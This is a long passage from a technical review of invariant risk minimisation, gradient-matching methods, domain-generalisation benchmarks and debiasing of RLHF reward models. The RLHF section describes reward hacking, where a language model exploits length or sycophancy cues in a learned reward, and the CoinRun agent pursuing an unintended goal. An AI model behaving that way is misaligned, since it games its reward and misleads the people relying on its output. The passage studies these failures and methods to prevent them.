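| IGA | Mean gradients | Approaches $2\,X_1$ as the penalty grows |
| Fishr | Variance of single-example gradients | Approaches $2\,X_1$ as the penalty grows |
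| IRMv1 | One derivative, which should be zero | Approaches $0.5\,X_1$ as the penalty grows |

The methods that ignore the size of the gradients keep the colour, because only their size distinguishes a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6. IRMv1 gives the best answer here, but it can fail when the digit is more reliable, as Kamath and colleagues showed by finding a rule that uses the colour.

### Fluctuating gradients

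Shi and colleagues checked whether Fish aligns gradients during training. With 15 environments of coloured shapes, the cosine similarity between gradients from different environments rose under Fish and stayed level under ERM.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, found that Fish behaved less favourably on other data. They measured the angles between Fish's updates and each environment's gradient on Colored MNIST and on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The angles fluctuated considerably, and those for different environments moved together less than they did under ERM. They attribute this to Fish's inner steps, which visit one environment after another, so that each round can pull the model in a different direction. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned the environments'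 gradients rather than how Fish's updates relate to them.

Their alternative, Pareto optimality gradient matching (POGM), trains a separate copy of the model on each environment, always from the same starting point. It records how far and in which direction each copy moved, $h_e$, and the average movement, $\bar h$. It then searches for the weighted average of the movements, $h_\pi$, that the average serves worst, and adds a step in that direction:

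$$h = \bar h + \kappa\,\|\bar h\|\,\frac{h_\pi}{\|h_\pi\|}$$

The number $\kappa$ limits how far the update can differ from the average, so the two are equal when $\kappa = 0$. The method does not require second derivatives or comparisons between every pair of environments.

POGM combines environments in a more balanced way, but that doesn't make it better at removing shortcuts they share. At the start of training on two-bit data, one environment moves the model's weights in the direction $(0.5, 0.8)$ and the other in the direction $(0.5, 0.6)$. Every weighted average of these adds at least 1.2 times as much to the colour weight as to the digit weight. Do and colleagues note the related limitation that POGM's environment weights can rescale an environment's gradient but not rotate it.

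The results on Colored MNIST are consistent with this. With validation data from the test environment, POGM scored 66.3%, compared with 57.8% for ERM, 61.8% for Fish and 68.8% for Fishr. In further tests with validation data from the training environments, every setting of POGM scored between 50.4% and 51.7%. Do and colleagues state as a corollary that their optimal solution is always better than ERM's, but that can't be true of accuracy in every new environment, because ERM is already optimal when the test data matches the pooled training data. On the realistic datasets in DomainBed, POGM did better than ERM, again with validation data from the test environment.

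### Matching the curvature as well

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, try to explain IRM, gradient matching and Fishr with a single theory. They start from a classifier that is optimal in all the training environments at once. Its gradient is zero in each, so gradients can't distinguish the environments there. The first difference appears in the Hessians, which determine how quickly the loss rises as the classifier moves away from the optimum. If the loss rises slowly in one environment and steeply in another, a classifier that is nearly optimal in the first can be poor in the second.

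Their bound makes this precise. The quantity $T$ is the most by which a nearly optimal classifier's excess loss in a new environment can exceed its excess loss in training. It satisfies

$$T \le \frac{\delta}{2}\,\max_{i \ne j}\|H_i - H_j\| + o(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ measures how far from the optimum the classifiers may be. If no classifier is optimal everywhere, the bound also includes differences between the gradients and between the environments' losses. Matching both gradients and Hessians should therefore work better than matching either alone.

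The two-bit example supports the case for using both gradients and Hessians. With squared loss, a linear classifier's Hessian contains the average products of its inputs. The average of $X_1X_2$ is 0.4 in one environment and 0.3 in the other, so the Hessians differ when the representation includes both inputs. Dropping either input makes the Hessians equal, so they can't be used alone to decide which one to drop. Gradients help identify the right input to keep because only the digit has the same best weight in both environments.

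The bound assumes that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. Mixing environments with colour errors of 10% and 20% gives an error between the two, so the bound does not apply to the usual test environment, where the error is 90%. Chen and colleagues argue that the assumption generally holds because a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution, but the mixture here can contain only the environments that someone collected.

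Closed-form moment alignment (CMA) adds two penalties to the average loss, one for differences between the environments' gradients and one for differences between their Hessians. It computes both penalties on the final linear classifier, where the gradients and Hessians have exact formulas. On Colored MNIST, a CMA training step took 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.03 for ERM and 4.2 for an earlier method that estimates the Hessians by random sampling. Memory can be a bottleneck. With 65 classes, the faster version of CMA needed about 75 gigabytes, while a slower version needed under 14.

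To test the theory where its main assumption holds, Chen and colleagues processed features from pretrained networks so that a single classifier could be optimal in every environment, then trained only that classifier. Compared with ERM, CMA raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 86.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.2% to 74.2% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the increase from 68.8% to 69.7% was not much larger than the standard errors. Fishr reached 71.6% on MultiNLI, higher than CMA, but only 69.6% on CelebA, lower than ERM. In the CelebA runs, the difference between the Hessians dropped sharply and worst-group accuracy rose when the gradient and Hessian penalties took effect, at about step 4,000. Because both penalties began together, the timing does not show how much of the improvement came from matching the Hessians.

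## Do these methods beat ordinary training on realistic data?

On image benchmarks, IRM has generally done about as well as ERM or worse. Gradient matching gains half a point or less on average when researchers choose settings without looking at the test environment. Results on individual datasets vary much more, with some large gains and some large losses.

### How DomainBed compares methods

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that trains every method under the same conditions. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so nobody could tell how much of a reported gain came from the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both worked on the original IRM paper.

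DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Two of them, Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits, are artificial. The other five, which include PACS and the camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues, have four to six environments each. The largest, DomainNet, has almost 600,000 pictures in 345 classes.

The benchmark holds out one environment, trains on the rest, and repeats this for each environment. For every method and held-out environment, it trains 20 networks with randomly drawn settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

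Someone then has to pick one network out of each 20. In ordinary machine learning, we would pick the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples. Here, held-out examples from the training environments may reward the wrong model, and a real user has no examples from the hidden one. DomainBed reports results under three rules:

- **Training-environment validation** picks the network with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. This assumes that the new environment resembles them.
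- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains each setting several times, leaving out a different training environment each time, and tests it on the one left out. This assumes that all the environments, including the new one, come from a common source.
- **Test-environment validation**, often called oracle selection, uses examples from the hidden environment. DomainBed limits the advantage by allowing one look per setting, at the end of training.

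Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark. They argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

### Why every method scored about 52% on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues reported a test accuracy of 66.9% for IRM on Colored MNIST. In DomainBed, with training-environment validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, and none of the other seven methods scored higher. The DomainBed scores are averages over three very different tests, so being close to 50% doesn't show that the models were guessing.

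The original experiment always tests on the environment where colour predicts the wrong label 90% of the time. DomainBed holds out each environment in turn, so in two of its three tests that environment is part of the training data.

| Colour wrong in hidden environment | Colour wrong in pooled training data | ERM, training validation | IRM, training validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
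| 10% | 55% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 90% | 15% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average | – | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

When the training data includes the reversed environment, colour is wrong about half the time overall, which makes it nearly useless for prediction. ERM then learns the digit and comes close to the 75% accuracy ceiling, so IRM can barely improve on it.

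When the reversed environment is hidden, colour is the better predictor in the validation data, as in the original task. Training-environment validation therefore picks a network that relies on colour, whatever the method, and that network scores 10% at test. With oracle selection, IRM reaches 65.2%, close to its original score, which was also selected using test accuracy. The two papers agree on what IRM can learn, and their results differ because of the averaging and the selection rule.

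Holding out one training environment for validation does not solve the problem. Colored MNIST has only two training environments at a time, so each trial run trains on just one, and with one environment IRM is the same as ERM. With this method, IRM scored 10.0% accuracy in the reversed environment.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate how well many methods perform, because spurious correlations in the validation data mislead the choice of model. This is clearly right for Colored MNIST. If it were the main problem on the realistic datasets, oracle selection should lift IRM above ERM there too.

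### Averages over seven datasets

With training-environment validation, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over all seven datasets and IRM averaged 66.0%. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, had the highest average in the original comparison, at 67.2%. Shi and colleagues later added Fish, which averaged 67.1%.

Most of IRM's deficit came from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. Over the other six datasets, IRM was 0.2 points behind. Fish gained 1.5 points over ERM on DomainNet and 1.1 on Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects, but lost 2.1 on the camera-trap images.

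ERM did so well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave it a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) and careful tuning. It scored 85.7% on PACS, where the best published result for any method had been 84.5%. They point out that the same advantages might also improve competing methods, so this result does not refute the earlier papers. But when they gave every method these advantages, none beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule.

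Ramé and colleagues added Fishr and compared it with more methods, including REx. Their baseline scores differ slightly from the originals. The table's last column is the oracle average recalculated without Colored MNIST.

| Method | Training validation | Oracle | Oracle, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 68.7% | 70.5% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| REx | 65.6% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
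| Fish | 67.1% | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| Fishr | 67.1% | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 69.2% | 71.0% |

Even with oracle selection, IRM, REx and Fish do not beat ERM on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST. Fishr's lead over ERM shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6 without Colored MNIST. Fishr still scores higher than ERM on all five realistic datasets under oracle selection, though the differences on PACS and the camera-trap images are within the standard errors.

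Ramé and colleagues defend oracle selection because they expect users to label a few examples from a new environment before relying on a model there. They also note that when many models predict equally well in the training environments, validation on those environments favours a low penalty weight. Both points are reasonable, but a user with labelled examples could also train on them, and a fair comparison would let ERM do so too.

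### Hospitals, comments and cameras

Koh and colleagues released WILDS in 2020 to test models on changes in data that occur in real applications. Unlike DomainBed, it has a fixed split for each dataset, usually with separate environments for validation. In the tumour image dataset, for example, three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Researchers can therefore select a model using an environment not seen in training, without using the test environment.

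Shi and colleagues compared Fish with published baselines on six of the datasets. Each entry shows the average and spread across ten runs for the tumour images and three for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRM | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images, accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 74.7 ± 0.07 |
| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 72.8 ± 0.0 |
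| Camera-trap animals, macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 22.0 ± 0.0 |
| Satellite images of land use, worst-region accuracy | 32.8 ± 0.5 | 33.5 ± 1.4 | 34.6 ± 0.0 |
| Satellite images of wealth, correlation | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.01 |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |

Fish's tiny spreads probably come from a mix-up of units. On the tumour images, a spread of 0.07 would be 7 percentage points if it were a fraction, close to the 6.0 in the appendix's figure of 79.5 ± 6.0. The spreads of 0.0 for comments and land use also fit the appendix's 0.5 and 0.6 points if those were converted to fractions and rounded.

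With the appendix figures, Fish's lead over ERM on tumour images is 6.2 points. The runs vary so much that this is only about 1.7 standard errors. The same appendix contains a warning about model selection:

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.3% | 59.2% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 60.9% |
| ERM | 84.3% | 73.3% |
| Fish | 82.5% | 79.5% |

These methods rank in exactly the opposite order at the test hospital from their order at the validation hospital, so anyone who used the validation results to choose between them would have picked the worst one for the test hospital.

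Fish's 17-point lead over ERM on toxic comments is the largest gain in the comparison, and it is well outside the spread between runs. The IRM penalty may have contributed little to IRM's ten-point gain on the same dataset. Reweighting the training examples scored 66.2%, almost the same as IRM, and Shi and colleagues mention that the baselines on this dataset used special sampling.

Shi and colleagues write that Fish beat all baselines on four datasets and came close to the best method on the other two, the product reviews and the camera traps. Their table supports this for the reviews, where Fish is half a point behind, but not for the camera traps, where Fish scored 22.0, below both CORAL (32.8) and their own run of ERM (25.1).

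### Comparisons from 2026

Recent papers include IRM in tests on images, industrial measurements and clinical text, but their designs make it hard to attribute the reported gains to IRM's penalty.

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) uses IRM only as a baseline for its own method, which trains a second network to recognise the shortcut, such as the background, and penalises the main network for using the same parts of the picture. All the networks started from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet photos. The table shows worst-group accuracy over three runs. The dog pictures are AI-generated images from the Spawrious benchmark, in which breeds are paired with different backgrounds at test time.

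| Dataset | ERM | IRM | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 25.1 ± 2.5 | 64.6 ± 0.9 | 67.6 ± 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | 23.7 ± 21.1 | 84.4 ± 3.0 | 87.5 ± 0.6 |
| Dog breeds, easy version | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 86.2 ± 3.1 | 88.1 ± 1.1 |
| Dog breeds, hard version | 54.9 ± 2.5 | 35.2 ± 2.3 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |

IRM's 61-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds is surprisingly large, and it may come from how the training examples were sampled rather than from IRM's penalty. ERM was trained on examples drawn at random, while IRM's were drawn equally from each environment. Four other methods that sampled by environment scored between 84.7% and 85.6%, although their penalties differ from IRM's and mostly from each other's. ERM's score is also far below the 60% to 73% reported for it in the Waterbirds comparisons by Creager, Huang and their colleagues.

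Sampling can greatly affect eX2L's results. In preliminary runs, Medina and colleagues kept one version of its penalty and switched from random sampling to equal sampling of every combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy on the validation data rose from 18% to 86%. I expect sampling also explains most of IRM's lead, but confirming this would require an ERM run with IRM's sampling.

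In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on industrial data from oil and gas drilling, where the drill bit can stick and then spin violently. They predicted how severe this would be from 60-second sequences of surface measurements, treating each well as an environment. They trained on six wells, tested on three others and averaged five runs. IRM reduced the error by about 8% and domain-adversarial training by about 11%. They don't report the spread between runs, so it is unclear whether either gain exceeds the usual variation from run to run.

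| Test well | Baseline | IRM | Adversarial training | Baseline, retrained on some data from the well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

(The entries are distances between the predicted and true curves, so lower is better.)

The baseline's recurrent layers feed straight into a single output, while the IRM and adversarial models have several extra layers before the output. Some of the improvement could therefore come from those layers rather than the penalty. Yahia and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 1, the middle of the five values they tried, because it gave the lowest prediction error.

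The last column is relevant to the argument about oracle selection. After brief retraining on the first 10% of labelled data from each new well, the baseline matched or beat IRM on all three. If users can get labels from the new environment, training on them may help more than an invariance penalty.

Tan and colleagues also found little gain from IRM over ERM on clinical and other text. Their toolkit keeps DomainBed's training procedure but lets the user set how strongly the source predicts the label in training and at test. They conclude that oracle selection also fails under these shifts.

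### Why are the gains so small?

One explanation is that most benchmarks lack the kind of change IRM was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, the environments in DomainBed change what the images look like but probably not which label an image should get. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". Ahuja, Wang and colleagues found no clear advantage for IRM when only the inputs change.

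The oracle results fit this explanation well. IRM beats ERM by 35 points when Colored MNIST's reversed environment is held out, but does worse than ERM on average over the other six datasets. However, IRM can fail even when the correlation changes. In the hard dog task, the backgrounds switch between breeds at test, and IRM does about 20 points worse than ERM.

The environments can also be unsuitable. The camera-trap dataset in WILDS has 245 training locations with about 580 photographs each, spread over as many as 186 species. That is roughly three pictures per species per camera, far too few to tell whether a classifier is optimal at each location. The product-review dataset has about 200 examples for each of its 5,008 training reviewers. Shi and colleagues blame the large number of environments for the poor results of most methods on these two datasets. Fish lost little performance on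 realistic images when random groups replaced the real environments, which also suggests that the real ones can be unsuitable.

IRM's invariance condition is hard to satisfy with any useful feature when label frequencies differ between sources as much as they do in Tan and colleagues' data. More data from the same sources would not make the condition suitable. Tan and colleagues instead require predictions to be independent of the source among examples with the same label, as Veitch and colleagues did for film ratings and genre.

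Optimisation failures explain some of the large losses. In Ramé and colleagues' comparison, IRM's oracle score on DomainNet was 28.0%, with a standard error of 5.1 points, so its training was evidently unreliable there. They also tested IGA, which matches average gradients. On Office-Home, IGA scored 56.9% when it matched the gradients of the whole network and 67.2% when it matched only those of the final classifier. ERM scored 66.4%.

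Better optimisation made a large difference on Colored MNIST, where colour is a strong shortcut, but very little on the ordinary pictures of Office-Home. When Ramé and colleagues smoothed Fishr's gradient variances over many batches, its oracle accuracy in the reversed environment of Colored MNIST rose from 34.0% to 58.9%, while its Office-Home average rose only from 67.5% to 68.2%. The same technique raised REx from 55.2% to 59.9% in the reversed environment but slightly lowered its Office-Home score.

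The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate. The networks for DomainBed's realistic datasets are all pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have features for shapes and objects that work in any environment, which would leave less for an invariance penalty to improve. However, ERM's strong results in DomainBed came from several changes at once, including a larger network and better tuning. None of these comparisons trained the same methods with and without pretraining.

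Pretraining doesn't prevent shortcuts. Medina and colleagues' ERM model started from a pretrained network and still misclassified most of the hardest Waterbirds group. Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer can be enough to fix such a model, which suggests that the useful features are often present but the classifier gives them too little weight. Chen and colleagues' gains from changing only the classifier's training are consistent with this.

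In the 2026 comparisons where IRM beat ERM by the widest margins, the sampling changed along with the penalty. A direct test would keep the architecture and sampling scheme fixed, and vary only the pretraining, the penalty weight and how much the shortcut differs between environments.

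## Do these methods carry over to language models and learned rewards?

Developers often train language models on a reward that is itself learned from data. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

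where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Predicting people's choices is a classification problem, so a reward model can solve it with shortcuts. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 70% of comparisons because careful answers tend to be longer. A reward model that uses only length is right 70% of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, as another such cue. These shortcuts matter more here than in the cow example because the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. Training can make its answers longer without making them more careful, which breaks the link between length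 and quality. Researchers call this reward hacking.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a platform game with monsters and lava. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent received a reward for reaching it. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only if it was on the way. It could still avoid obstacles, but it used that skill to pursue a different goal. The safety concern is that a more capable system could pursue an unintended goal just as competently.

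An invariance penalty could not have fixed the CoinRun agent using its original training levels. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every level, so no partition of those levels could separate the two goals. Training needed to include some levels with the coin somewhere other than the end, or some other information about which goal was intended.

### Does scale remove the problem?

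Language models train on far more varied data than the image classifiers in earlier sections, but variety may not remove such confusions when a relevant variable is hidden. Suppose people wearing shorts buy ice cream on 60% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones. In a town where 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, the right prediction for someone in shorts is 50%. In a town where only 20% of those days are sunny, it is 20%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, with no information about the weather or the town, predicts 35%, which is wrong in both.

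More data from the same towns makes the 35% estimate more precise but no more useful in either town. Data from a third town changes the average, but one number still can't be right everywhere. The mistake gets worse if someone uses the predictor to make decisions. For example, recommending shorts would not sell more ice cream, even though shorts predict ice cream sales.

This argument has good replies. A longer passage of text often mentions the weather or the town, so the variable is no longer hidden. Text also contains explanations of causes, from which a model can learn that sunshine increases ice cream sales. One correct explanation may also take less capacity to store than many separate shortcuts. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) describes the "scaling hypothesis" that, with enough data, a model would see every correlation in every environment and would not need an explicit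 invariance principle, but he replies that the world keeps producing new environments.

Scale should remove many shortcuts that fail somewhere in the training data, provided the model can tell when they fail. It gives less protection against shortcuts that hold throughout the data, and the tests of o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash described earlier show that some remained in mid-2025. The argument from scale is also weaker for preference data, since there are far fewer human comparisons than pages of text. Moya, Matlia and colleagues explain in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) that even unlimited comparisons from one distribution can leave a model relying on spurious features. This happens if those features predict the preferred answer directly or correlate with features that do.

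### What is an environment for text?

For text, an environment can be a source of data, as before, or a way of asking a question. The table lists some plausible choices.

| Environment | Shortcut it could expose | When invariance would be the wrong aim |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | House style and formatting | The same words mean different things in different sources |
| Annotator group | One group's taste for long or flattering answers | The groups want different things for good reasons |
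| Prompt framing | Reacting to alarming words instead of the actual request | The framing changes what the person needs |
| Persona | Agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe | The right answer depends on who is asking |
| Rewritten versions of one problem | Vocabulary from one subject | The rewriting changes the logic |

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald and colleagues instead chose the shortcuts and varied their strength. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats different wordings of the same intent as environments. This has an advantage over dividing photographs by camera or hospital, because the same request can appear in every environment. If only the wording changes, a systematic difference in the answers must come from the wording. But someone still has to check that the rewording preserved the intent.

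### Learning from human preferences

An early attempt to use invariance in RLHF inferred its environments during training. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, wanted to stop models from improving quickly on easy prompts while neglecting hard ones. Their method trains a classifier to sort the model's answers into two groups whose average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible. The language model then maximises

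$$\text{average return} - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two groups' returns and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The grouping step resembles EIIL, and the penalty resembles REx. The method also adjusts the KL penalty, a standard term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The KL penalty is stronger for answers that probably belong to the group with higher returns.

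Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and separately on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with an ordinary KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each version won and lost against PPO; the rest were ties.

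| Version | Harmful queries, won / lost | Helpful queries, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| Without the group penalty | 31.1 / 30.1 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 29.3 / 24.4 |
| Without the adaptive KL penalty | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |

The group penalty contributed more than the adaptive KL penalty on all three tasks. The full method had a smaller lead over direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On harmful queries, human judges preferred the full method in 30.5% of comparisons and DPO in 26.5%, while GPT-4 rated them practically equal.

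These results support training more evenly across prompts, but they don't show that the method removes shortcuts. The method equalises the scores that a fixed reward model gives to two groups. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model can keep the penalty low by writing long answers for both groups. REx had a similar weakness in the thermometer regression, where equalising the risks selected the wrong feature.

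**Splitting the reward model's representation.** *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also aims to remove spurious cues, but doesn't use environments. Its reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training also removes the information it would need to do so. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation.

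Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM with a planted shortcut. In the training data, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, the phrase would identify the preferred answer in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds of answer, so it no longer indicated which one was preferred. The table shows accuracy in predicting preferences. The figures in brackets show the change from a model trained and tested without the phrase.

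| Reward model | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% (−11.4) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| GoalRM | 62.2% (−8.9) | 56.9% (−3.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

CausalRM lost the least accuracy, but it isn't clear from its objective how it would recognise a shortcut. If the added phrase predicts preferences, the preference loss encourages the model to keep it in the part of the representation that determines the reward, and the second network helps remove it from the other part. A penalty on how much information the reward part retains may discourage some shortcuts. InfoRM, which uses a similar penalty without splitting the representation, already avoids most of the standard model's drop in accuracy. Lin and colleagues' theorem about pooled data still applies, so CausalRM must depend on some assumption about which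 cues are easy to discard.

Without the planted phrase, the gains were smaller. On new datasets, CausalRM predicted preferences with 85.6% accuracy for mathematics and 62.3% for dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for the standard reward model. The gap between CausalRM and the standard reward model was wider when each was used to train a language model. On new mathematics datasets, the language model answered 89.6% of problems correctly when trained with CausalRM, 83.1% with the standard reward model and 88.5% with GoalRM.

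Yang and colleagues also found that CausalRM's average score barely changed with the length of a mathematical solution, while the other reward models tended to score longer solutions lower. This is weaker evidence of length bias than it seems, because the preference loss compares answers to the same problem, and adding a constant to every score for one problem doesn't change the loss. Longer solutions may belong to harder problems, so the lower scores could reflect differences between problems rather than length.

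Ng and colleagues also try to separate spurious features from those that reflect intended preferences. They assume that hidden variables of both kinds generate the text, and prove that the non-spurious ones can be recovered if the data fit their model. Their approach relies on these assumptions instead of comparing environments.

**Training on ties.** Selective Tie Learning changes the preference data instead. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, such as the number of emojis. Training treats each answer as the winner half the time, so the feature carries no information about which is better. Moya and colleagues work out which ties are most useful for a model trained with DPO. In their linear analysis, the gradient of the tie loss with respect to the spurious weights is

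$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d,$$

where $d$ is the difference in spurious features, $m$ is the difference in reward that the model already assigns to the two answers, and $\beta$ is DPO's regularisation strength. If $m$ is zero, the model is already indifferent and the tie teaches it nothing. A simple selection rule therefore picks the ties with the largest absolute $m$.

Moya and colleagues tested this rule on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in two tasks where the shortcut reversed at test time. In the first, the model had to recommend hotels after training on data in which irrelevant details, such as the building's age, predicted quality. In the second, it had to prefer safe answers after training on data in which those answers usually contained more emojis. Accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On the emoji task,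 it was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

Each tie in these experiments came from a known transformation, such as deleting the emojis. Ties can remove a shortcut without the need to compare environments, but someone has to know which features can change without affecting quality. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments use controlled shortcuts and that building reliable ties for natural preference data is still an open problem.

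### Rewriting one problem in several subjects

A model might learn to solve a problem about money and then fail when the same logic appears in a problem about medicine. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) build environments to prevent this in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. In distillation, a smaller student model, here the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, learns from the written reasoning of a larger teacher, here GPT-4.5. The teacher extracted the logical structure from a bank of 50,000 problems and wrote versions set in mathematics, medicine, law and science.

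The method, which is unrelated to the earlier IGA despite sharing its initials, computes a gradient for each subject. For every parameter, it takes the average gradient $\bar g$ and the variance $V$ across subjects, then uses the update

$$\bar g\,e^{-\tau V}.$$

This method shrinks the gradient entries that differ, and the number $\tau$ sets how strongly. Fish instead rewards gradients that point the same way. Developers commonly fine-tune large models through adapters, which are small sets of added weights, so a final step converts the update into a form that the adapters can use.

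The table shows accuracy on test problems outside the training distribution. Pareto-GS was the strongest competing method.

| Training method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| Pareto-GS | 73.2% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Four subjects, ordinary average gradient | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Four subjects, with suppression | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% |

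Nearly 70% of the improvement over ERM came from the rewritten problems alone. Training on them with an ordinary average gradient beat every competing method. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of their advantage over Pareto-GS to these problems, which suggests that the competing methods trained without them. The comparison with IRM therefore doesn't establish which method is better when both train on the same data.

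The smaller gain from suppressing updates is harder to interpret. In the two-bit example, the starting gradients for colour are $-0.8$ and $-0.6$, so their variance is 0.01. At the published setting of $\tau = 0.5$, the method reduces the colour update by 0.5%. If every gradient entry in a large network were smaller than 0.001, the reduction would be less than one part in a million. The published algorithm lists no step that rescales the gradients, so the source of the reported gain is unclear.

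In the component tests, replacing the matched problems with random pairs lowered accuracy by exactly 5.8 points on all three benchmarks, and using a stricter yes-or-no mask lowered it by exactly 2.1 on all three. Results from repeated runs varied by about half a point, so such close agreement is unlikely to arise by chance, and these numbers need independent replication.

In one control, versions of the same problem appeared in both the training and test data, and the student scored 89.2% on ARB, slightly above its teacher's 88.7%. A student can recognise a familiar logical structure in a new setting, so anyone building such environments has to keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the split.

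### Learning from wrong solutions

Training on incorrect reasoning can also help a model generalise, although the connection to IRM is only an interpretation. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from the language model Qwen3-8B and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They trained some models on correct solutions and others on an equal number of incorrect ones. The table shows average accuracy after training on mathematics. Each pair lists the model trained on correct solutions first.

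| Model | Mathematics, correct / incorrect | General reasoning, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% / 37.2% | 41.5% / 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% / 53.5% | 51.4% / 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% / 63.8% | 65.9% / 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% / 74.1% | 71.3% / 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% / 20.5% | 36.7% / 51.1% |

Incorrect solutions gave every model better results on general reasoning, by about 12 points on average. When Tian and colleagues trained on general-knowledge questions instead, incorrect solutions improved mathematics results by only 2 points on average, and the two largest models did not benefit.

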